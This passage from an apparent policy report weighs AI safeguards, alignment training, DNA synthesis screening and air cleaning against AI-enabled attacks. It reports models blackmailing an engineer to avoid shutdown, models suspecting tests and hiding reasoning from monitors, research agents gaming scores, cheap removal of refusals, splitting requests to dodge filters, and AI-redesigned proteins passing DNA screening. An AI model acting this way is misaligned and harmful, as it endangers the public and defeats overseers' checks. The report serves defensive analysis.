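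| Event | Dosing limit: the chemical pump is too small to deliver a poisonous dose, whatever command it receives | Account suspension: the developer spots the attack in the gang's requests and cuts off its access | Shared alerts: a utility that has met the same attack tells others what to look for and which connections to block |
| Post-event | Offline backups: engineers rebuild the control computers from copies that the intruders couldn't reach | Usage records: the developer's logs show investigators what the gang asked for and help the developer block similar requests | Emergency supply: neighbouring utilities send water by pipe or tanker |

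The shared alerts and emergency supply are adapted from suggestions for critical infrastructure in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The manual valves follow the US National Academies' advice to use less information technology in critical places, which they describe as the most basic way to improve cybersecurity. With manual valves, the utility loses the convenience of remote control and has to keep staff on site. The dosing limit is passive protection, so it works even if nobody notices the attack, while account suspension and shared alerts help only if someone notices in time.

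Misuse filters, identity checks and access limits all belong in the pre-event cell of the AI column. For example, the developer could offer its best hacking tools only to security firms that had proved who they were. These safeguards change what an attacker can get from the AI but don't change the model or the waterworks, so they are neither alignment nor hardening.

Safeguards and alignment also fail in different ways. If a thief copies a model's parameters, the filters, identity checks and usage records stay on the developer's servers. The copy keeps its trained refusals, although Bernardi and colleagues point out that small teams can often remove them cheaply. If the gang switches to an open-weight model, it escapes all of the developer's safeguards and can train away the refusals, but the six measures in the other two columns work as before.

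Those six aren't necessarily the better investment, because they may protect far fewer places. Suppose a country has 1,000 water utilities, and criminals can choose among five capable models. A perfect filter on one model would protect all 1,000 utilities, as well as hospitals and banks, against that model, but the criminals could switch to the other four. A dosing limit at one utility would protect it whichever model they used, but would do nothing for the other 999. Comparing the two therefore requires knowing how easily criminals can switch models and how much it would cost to install the limit at every utility.

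Another planner might fill in the cells differently, as the influenza planners admitted of their own table.

### Changing capabilities or adapting to them

Bernardi and colleagues sort countermeasures by where they act in a chain of five steps. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Capability-modifying measures act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and acts on the other three.

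Adaptation consists of avoidance, defence and remedy. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate them with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal secret files. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for instance by keeping staff contact details away from criminals. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, through training, warnings about suspicious emails, and a rule that staff need a colleague's approval to open sensitive files. Remedy limits the consequences of a successful theft. For example, the company can place false documents among the real ones in advance, so that the stolen files are worth less to buyers.

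If "the event" is the attack, avoidance, defence and remedy roughly match Haddon's three rows. Capability-modifying measures mostly belong in the AI column. They include refusal training, filters, gradual release to more users, and access only through the developer's servers. This scheme therefore puts alignment and safeguards on the same side. Its main division is between measures that act on AI capabilities and their spread, and the rest of society's responses to the results.

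The division is less clear when the AI itself is the source of harm. One worked example concerns people losing control to AI decision-makers. The defences it classes as adaptation include investing heavily in alignment, that is, in making AI systems act as people wish even where humans can't supervise them effectively.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation needs more attention, and one of their three reasons is that controls on capabilities become less practical as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. To control every model above a fixed level of capability, governments would eventually have to supervise small firms and perhaps individuals.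 The argument is strong for abilities that many models already have but weaker for the newest ones. Bernardi and colleagues accept that controls based on relative performance may remain feasible, and such controls would give everyone else time to adapt.

They also argue that safeguards can fail. Some developers release models without safeguards, users find ways around them, and thieves may steal a model. This is a good reason not to rely on safeguards alone. But external defences fail too, as the Dutch emergency line's backups did, so we can't use this argument to decide whether the next dollar should go to safeguards or external defences.

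The remaining reason is that limits on capabilities block good uses along with bad ones. Removing a model's knowledge of virology may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists trying to fight disease. Adaptation can reduce the danger while leaving the knowledge available. Backups and spare water supplies, for example, restrict nobody. Other adaptations do restrict people, including limits on automated decisions in high-stakes work and a requirement that social media users prove they are human, both of which Bernardi and colleagues list.

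Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI may change faster than institutions can respond. They compare their two categories to cutting greenhouse gas emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, and cite an estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. The comparison shows that a large public programme can fund both, but it doesn't establish the right split for AI.

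### Where the matrix strains

Haddon's rows suit harms with a clear before and after, which many AI harms lack. Hoffmann mentions the effects of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships. These effects rarely appear as separate incidents, so they are hard to record in incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, classifies harm that exists only in aggregate as "systemic". Researchers can apply that label to damage to a labour market, for example, but a planner can't use it to work out when the event began.

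One solution is to treat such harms like chronic disease, planning to prevent exposure, catch damage early and treat it. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow methods from air pollution research, where the dose and length of exposure matter more than any single moment. They outline a study that would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression, record their chatbot use for 12 months, and count new cases. The results would still be hard to interpret, because adolescents prone to depression may be more likely to use chatbots in the first place.

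Other harms come from the conditions under which companies build AI. The essay *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that most existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) is "structural", like climate change. Its examples include developers racing each other and teams finding excuses to cut corners on safety. Competition fits in the matrix under the social environment before the event, but a single cell can't show that the same pressure may weaken refusal training, filters and testing all at once. A gradual loss of human influence over decisions is equally hard to place.

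A further difficulty is that AI systems change. In *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain that traditional hazard analysis works best when harm comes from broken parts and the system doesn't learn or adapt. A system that contains AI can be dangerous even when every part works as intended. They prefer a method that maps who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. An AI may appear on such a map twice, as a controller and as something people try to control. The map shows connections that are missing from the matrix's separate cells, although Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for AI more capable than humans.

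Change also makes evidence outdated. A developer can update a chatbot between two rounds of a study, so the later results may describe a different product. Planners would have to revise an AI matrix regularly, as the influenza planners recommended for a changing virus.

Finally, the host may also be the user. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth* (2026) summarises reports that chatbots contributed to psychological distress and suicides among American children and teenagers. The matrix can accommodate a host who is also the user, as drivers are, but a car doesn't adjust to its driver's state of mind. Parikh and colleagues point out that a chatbot adapts to each person, so two teenagers who use the same one every day may have very different exposures. Because the user and the chatbot keep changing each other, a planner can't fill in the host and vehicle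 columns separately.

People who avoid AI can be hosts too. In a US survey that Parikh and colleagues cite, 57 per cent of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The other 43 per cent may still have an AI system judge their insurance claims or set their waiting time in an emergency department. Avoiding chatbots doesn't protect them from this, so their protection has to come from the institutions that use AI and the rules those institutions follow.

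## How much harm can aligning the model prevent?

Alignment acts earlier than institutions and their rules because it changes what a model does in the first place. How much harm it prevents depends on how reliably training changes behaviour, including in situations the trainers didn't anticipate, and on how many of the models in use have been trained this way.

### From feedback to written principles

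A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. At this stage it will continue any text plausibly, whether that text is a recipe or a threat. Developers then train it on example conversations in which an assistant answers well. The next step is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. The language model can learn to refuse requests in the same way, if people prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making a bomb.

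This kind of feedback teaches a model which answer people preferred but not why, and it covers only the kinds of request the developer included. Some developers therefore also train on written principles. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, has a constitution of about 20,000 words that describes the values and character Claude should have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how Anthropic uses it to train Claude on examples and in reinforcement learning. For instance, a model can draft an answer to a hard question, compare the draft with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. The developer then trains on the rewritten answer.

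### Teaching the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested AI models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior in Anthropic's own models mostly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, whereas in the tests the model had tools and acted on its own. In unfamiliar situations, it seemed to fall back on patterns from its earlier training data, which included science fiction about badly behaved machines. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

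The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of extra data and measured how often it took the harmful option, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Dataset sizes are in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Extra training data | Size | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the assistant behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
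| Similar dilemmas, with the assistant also explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect, even though each showed the assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the tests. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped far more. The advice data is the most encouraging case because it least resembled the tests. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet the model trained on them behaved better when it had to act. That model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer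 to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Training on a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment didn't test whether the benefit would last through long training on tasks such as coding, where only completing the work is rewarded.

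Training directly on the test scenarios lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on a separate set of audits, so a developer who does this loses a way of finding out whether the model is safe. Anthropic had used such scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

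Leaving bad examples out of the training data does not reliably prevent bad behavior either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted habits in Google's Gemini, including blackmail in the same contrived scenario. They traced the blackmail largely to the older model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed the habit, but deleting the questions and answers did not. Nobody yet knows which features of the remaining data transmit the habit.

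### Letting AI search for the training methods

Developing these methods takes a lot of researchers' time, and AI agents can now do part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The rules forbade training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

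The score was the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed. If an untrained model scores 40 out of 100 on a test and the method raises that to 70, it has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so a method couldn't score well by improving on only some of the tests.

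According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, they also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one test, the gains did not carry over to others, consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' findings on narrow training.

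The agents also outscored 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise methods and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while the human proposals averaged 20 per cent. Claude's best method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The agents could revise a method after seeing its score and made roughly 150 attempts per fault, while the humans had no chance to revise theirs. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be partly luck, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The more useful finding may be that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

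The corrected models also scored lower on a test of how exactly they followed instructions, for all ten faults and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected a method only when the loss was too large to be chance, and with 200 questions these losses could have been chance. A developer selling a commercial model might still find them unacceptable.

In a trial closer to real use, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

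All of this depends on faults that someone can measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Benchmarks guard against this where they exist. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and those faults could become dangerous in more capable models. Their agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. A monitor caught these attempts, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from them, but an agent more determined to cheat might have hidden its reasoning.

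### Does good behaviour in tests carry over?

Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic about alignment training than these experiments might suggest. Lindsey (2026) wrote for the team in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some carefully made data generalises well but that the obvious approach of demonstrating good behaviour does not. Lindsey's statement is the better guide to what a typical attempt achieves, because it came seven months later and drew on the company's wider experience with stronger models, while Kutasov and colleagues tested older, smaller models in a handful of scenarios.

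Recent incidents with Claude models have also tested the more hopeful view. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that future ones were a serious worry. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

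Test results have improved since then. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits far less often than Mythos 5 did in a deliberately weakened test environment. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment test.

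A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so tests can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model suspects a test in nine trials out of ten and behaves perfectly in all nine, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the trials it believes are real. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1 per cent, a tenth of the rate when it believes the situation is real. This example is close to the worst case, since a model may voice suspicion without changing its behaviour. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero for misalignment in tests that it had recognised as tests.

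So far, evaluators have noticed such suspicions mainly by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, evaluators will need to inspect models' internal activity directly, which is one reason Lindsey's team has turned to that work.

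An AI agent that chooses blackmail in 1 per cent of test dilemmas is safer than one that chooses it in 22 per cent, even if both figures understate the true rate. But nobody can yet tell from such scores how often an agent will cause harm in ordinary use, whereas highway officials could compare deaths with and without seat belts.

### Whose models alignment reaches

Alignment protects the public only from models that their developers have aligned well, and only as long as no one undoes the training. Either condition may fail for open-weight models, so the value of aligning the leading closed models depends partly on how far the open ones lag behind them.

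Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's combined benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Developers of closed models may have stronger unreleased ones, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably greater. The lag in hacking ability also appears longer than the general lag.

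For misuse, these figures mean that refusals on the best closed models only delay access to a new ability by some months, unless the developers of open-weight models withhold it too. Refusals prevent less harm as open-weight models improve, because blocked attackers can switch to them. Suppose refusals block 100 attacks that would each do one unit of harm, and 80 of the attackers switch to an open-weight model. If attacks with that model do half as much harm, the refusals still prevent 60 units. Once the model has improved enough for attacks to do 90 per cent as much harm, the refusals prevent only 28.

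Moonshot could train its models to refuse harmful requests as thoroughly as any closed developer does, but people who download the weights can undo that training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. The leading open-weight models are now much larger and presumably cost more to alter.

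Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This is harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because stripping away refusals can't expose what the model never learned. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, doubling the share of tasks that every downloaded copy fails. But the previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the new model's gain.

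Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product. Someone with suitable material could also teach the model the missing knowledge, although that takes more work than removing refusals. Removing data should work best where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and ordinary users rarely need it. It is a poor fit for hacking because the same knowledge helps people find and fix flaws in their own software.

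The lag matters differently for misaligned AI. While a criminal looks for the model with the weakest safeguards, a misaligned AI does harm wherever someone happens to run it. Aligning the most widely used models therefore reduces this danger by leaving fewer misaligned agents at work, though it doesn't make agents that run on other models any safer.

### Harmless requests in harmful plans

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that whether a piece of text does harm usually depends on who uses it and for what, which is information the model doesn't have. A fraudster who wants to steal passwords can ask for a polite email telling staff to read an attached document, and thousands of honest managers ask for the same thing. The harmful part is the attachment, which the fraudster adds later.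 Because the requests are the same, no amount of training could enable the model to tell them apart.

A developer could train the model to refuse every request of this kind, but honest users would lose a useful service and the fraudster could write the email by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse, and concluded that defences against misuse have to lie mainly outside the model. For example, a mail system can scan the attachment whether a person or a model wrote the email.

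The argument is convincing for requests that look ordinary, but weaker when a request's harmful purpose is obvious, such as one for help in spreading a disease through a crowd. Few honest users need an answer to that, so refusing does little harm. An attacker can divide the plan into harmless-looking questions, but this takes time and enough expertise to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. People who lack that expertise gain the most from AI's help, and they are also the least able to disguise what they are doing.

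The developer can also look at more than one request at a time. Suppose a filter has an independent one-in-twenty chance of recognising each of an attacker's disguised requests, and the developer closes the account as soon as it recognises one. The chance of getting through fifty requests is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so the filter would stop about 92 per cent of projects that need that many.

Attackers can weaken this defence by spreading their questions over many accounts, which is one reason for identity checks. False alarms also limit it. If the filter wrongly flags one honest request in 10,000, a million customers who each make fifty requests will set off about 5,000 false alarms, which staff will have to separate from the few real attacks. The defence does not cover people who run an open-weight model.

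Account monitoring is a safeguard, so anyone who gives this reply accepts part of Narayanan and Kapoor's point. The remaining dispute is whether it is worth the money for developers to make attacks harder. It may not be if a cheap mail scanner would work against every fraudster. But forcing an attacker to spend extra months on disguise could be valuable where outside defences are slow or expensive to build.

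Their objection is also weaker when the harm comes from misaligned AI, because it depends on a person hiding the purpose of a request from the model.

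## Can screening and public health defences stop AI-assisted biological attacks?

Even with an AI model's help, a person who wants to start an epidemic has to learn what to do, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release a pathogen, which then has to spread. Defences exist for each of these steps. In the table, the event is the release.

| Step | Main defences | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker forms a plan | Policing and the fear of arrest | Pre-event |
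| The attacker learns what to do | Model refusals and account monitoring | Pre-event |
| The attacker obtains materials | DNA synthesis screening, controls on collections of live pathogens | Pre-event |
| The attacker does the laboratory work | Customer checks by laboratories that do work for hire | Pre-event |
| The pathogen reaches people and spreads | Cleaner air, germicidal light, protective equipment, early detection | Event |
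| People fall ill | Vaccines and treatments | Post-event |

If the steps were independent, the chance of an outbreak would be the product of the chances of getting past each step, so a defence that halved any one of those chances would halve the chance of an outbreak. In practice, attackers can look for ways around the early defences. The later defences work the same way whether the pathogen came from a laboratory or from nature.

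### How much does AI help novices?

The early defences are worth more if AI enables many people to attempt what they couldn't have attempted alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest randomised trial of AI assistance for novices in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the AI models of mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

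AI did help with parts of the work, such as growing cells, which took novices with AI less time and fewer attempts. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) adds that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 tasks. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the trial and also funds DNA screening. The same people attempted all the tasks, so the 17 results are not independent. Only about nine people finished the workflow, too few to rule out that AI doubled or halved a novice's chance of finishing.

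Models do much better on written tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, found in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored all the human experts on its tests of biological knowledge. The trial's researchers warn that such scores may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and some skills come only with practice.

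But the models in the trial are now well over a year old, and AI agents have since taken on some of the computer work. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could begin to operate specialist biological software, which could lower the expertise it requires. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the current models, so planners should probably treat the 2025 result as a lower bound. If AI doubles the number of attackers who get as far as ordering DNA, a screening system that stops a fixed share of them will prevent twice as many attacks.

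### How suppliers screen orders

Companies make synthetic DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. In a comparison reported by the Institute for Progress, synthetic DNA looked like the most promising of more than 200 points for interrupting a biological attack, which included pipettes and safety cabinets. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order shows who is buying and what they want.

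To screen an order, the supplier first confirms the customer's identity, looks for a link to a real institution or a record of published research, and checks sanctions lists. Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a specialist reviews any match and may ask the customer what the order is for. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the supplier can refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

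Screening software costs very little, and some of it is free. Checking customers costs more because staff do much of it by hand. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7 to 20 per cent to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent.

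Suppliers also need to agree on what counts as dangerous. No government has specified this in enough detail, so companies use different databases. If a database flags too few orders, a dangerous one may get through, but flagging too many annoys honest customers.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss a sequence that someone has rewritten. AI design tools can propose proteins that differ in sequence from a known toxin but might still work like it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), a team led from Microsoft, tested how well screening detects such proteins. According to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*, they used openly available AI to generate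 more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems.

Thousands of variants passed undetected. The researchers then worked with the providers to update the software. In a second trial, the systems caught 97 per cent of the sequences judged most dangerous, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier misses, which were counted across all the variants. Still, the researchers and providers largely repaired the weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it.

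Nobody made the proteins, so the study can't show how many of the variants that passed would have been harmful. According to the Institute for Progress, researchers later redesigned a few harmless proteins in a similar way, and these did not reliably keep their function. That is somewhat reassuring about the design tools of 2023, but better tools may produce variants that work. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also points out that a list of known threats offers little protection against a sequence unlike anything on it. Some developers are therefore building software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles.

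Views on the urgency of AI-enabled evasion have shifted quickly. In June 2026, Sentinel Bio wrote that it was not the most pressing problem. In November, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening methods may be "inadequate without further patches" because of AI agents. They added that they would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped.

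### Suppliers that don't screen

Better screening software only helps at companies that use it. About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. Members of an industry consortium have screened voluntarily for more than a decade. Other companies have little commercial reason to screen, since they would be paying for a public benefit and there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

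Suppliers have done badly in tests of their screening. A Sentinel Bio team had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office and was asked no questions. The team also cites a 2025 study which suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed the study's methods, but the team reports that several unpublished tests support its general finding. The testers withheld those results to avoid revealing which suppliers were vulnerable, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking them.

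Sentinel Bio built a model with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande in which an attacker chooses a supplier, may be refused or reported, and may try again. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, while gains come quickly above 50 or 60 per cent. Sentinel Bio's target is 80 per cent.

A simpler calculation shows that an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen, they catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and the attacker picks suppliers at random. Each order then has a 28 per cent chance of success, and an attacker who can keep trying without consequences will eventually succeed. If police stop the attacker after half of all refusals, the overall chance of success is 44 per cent. If only 20 per cent of suppliers screen, it rises to 90 per cent. An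 attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them and succeed on the first attempt.

The Institute for Progress therefore wants attackers to be unsure whether an order will be screened, and compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas an attacker may need only a few deliveries. Nobody has data on how easily screening deters would-be bioterrorists, so the 80 per cent target is a reasonable goal rather than a measured threshold.

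Some dangerous orders escape detection even when every gene supplier screens. A customer may split an order among several companies so that none sees enough of it to recognise the danger. To spot split orders, suppliers would need to share information through a common clearing house, and early work on one has begun. Short pieces of DNA are also harder to screen, because they carry less information than whole genes and up to five times as many companies make them.

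Benchtop synthesisers print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the customer doesn't have to order it from a supplier. Manufacturers can build screening into new machines, which is far easier than adding it to thousands already in use. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that, as far as they could tell, nobody worked full-time on securing these machines.

### The rules in December 2026

The United States has gone furthest on DNA screening. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that, to qualify, suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that a federal standards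 agency has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers only declared that they screened. The new policy has the agency test them, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. It takes full effect in October 2027. But it doesn't apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and a supplier that serves only them has no duty to screen. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, alongside American DNA manufacturers, called for such a law in an open letter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support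 of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents the letter.

The policy also creates a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest buyers need the list to comply, but attackers can use it to see which companies to avoid, which is why the Institute for Progress had advised against publishing one. A law covering every supplier would largely remove this conflict within the United States.

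Biosecurity researchers interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy with reservations, according to Wang's (2026) summary in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"). Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought it would make misuse harder but objected that it leaves pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides unchecked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it covers only new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require them to.

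Britain published screening guidance in 2024 but has not made it compulsory. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law. The EU is considering a Biotech Act that would require screening and reporting and would also cover benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. In June the law firm Arthur Cox reported that full negotiations on the main proposal had not begun.

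National rules can still influence suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market may spread screening faster than diplomacy would. At least one German supplier has already adopted better software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

### Protection against any pathogen

Cleaner air protects people even if no one has identified the pathogen or knows who released it. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of airborne germs is inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the room's air, so going from two air changes an hour to seven cuts the concentration by about 70 per cent.

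Filtering indoor air need not be expensive. *Characterizing the performance of a do-it-yourself (DIY) box fan air filter* (Dal Porto et al., 2022) reports that a household fan taped to five filters cost about $75 and cleaned at least 600 cubic feet of air a minute. In a classroom of 200 cubic metres, that adds five air changes an hour, though the school also has to pay for electricity and replacement filters and put up with the noise.

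How much cleaner air protects each person depends on the dose they would otherwise inhale. In a standard model, the chance of infection is 1 − *e*^(−dose). Cutting the dose by 70 per cent reduces a 10 per cent risk to about 3 per cent, but it reduces a 95 per cent risk only to about 59 per cent. Extremely contagious pathogens therefore require much cleaner air.

Germicidal ultraviolet light can disinfect indoor air. Escombe and colleagues piped air from a hospital ward in Lima to guinea pigs (*Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission*, 2009). Tuberculosis infected 35 per cent of the animals when the ward's lamps were off and 9.5 per cent when they were on. Those lamps shine above people's heads because ordinary germicidal light harms eyes and skin. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength that penetrates skin much less, so it can shine on occupied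 space. Eadie and colleagues found that it reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4 per cent, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour (*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, 2022).

Ultraviolet light has performed less well in ordinary buildings than in sealed test chambers. For *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults*, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) installed ultraviolet units in Australian care homes and recorded about a tenth fewer infections, a difference that could have been due to chance. Chamber tests overstate the benefit because people also catch diseases in rooms without lamps and from others who are too close for the light to act.

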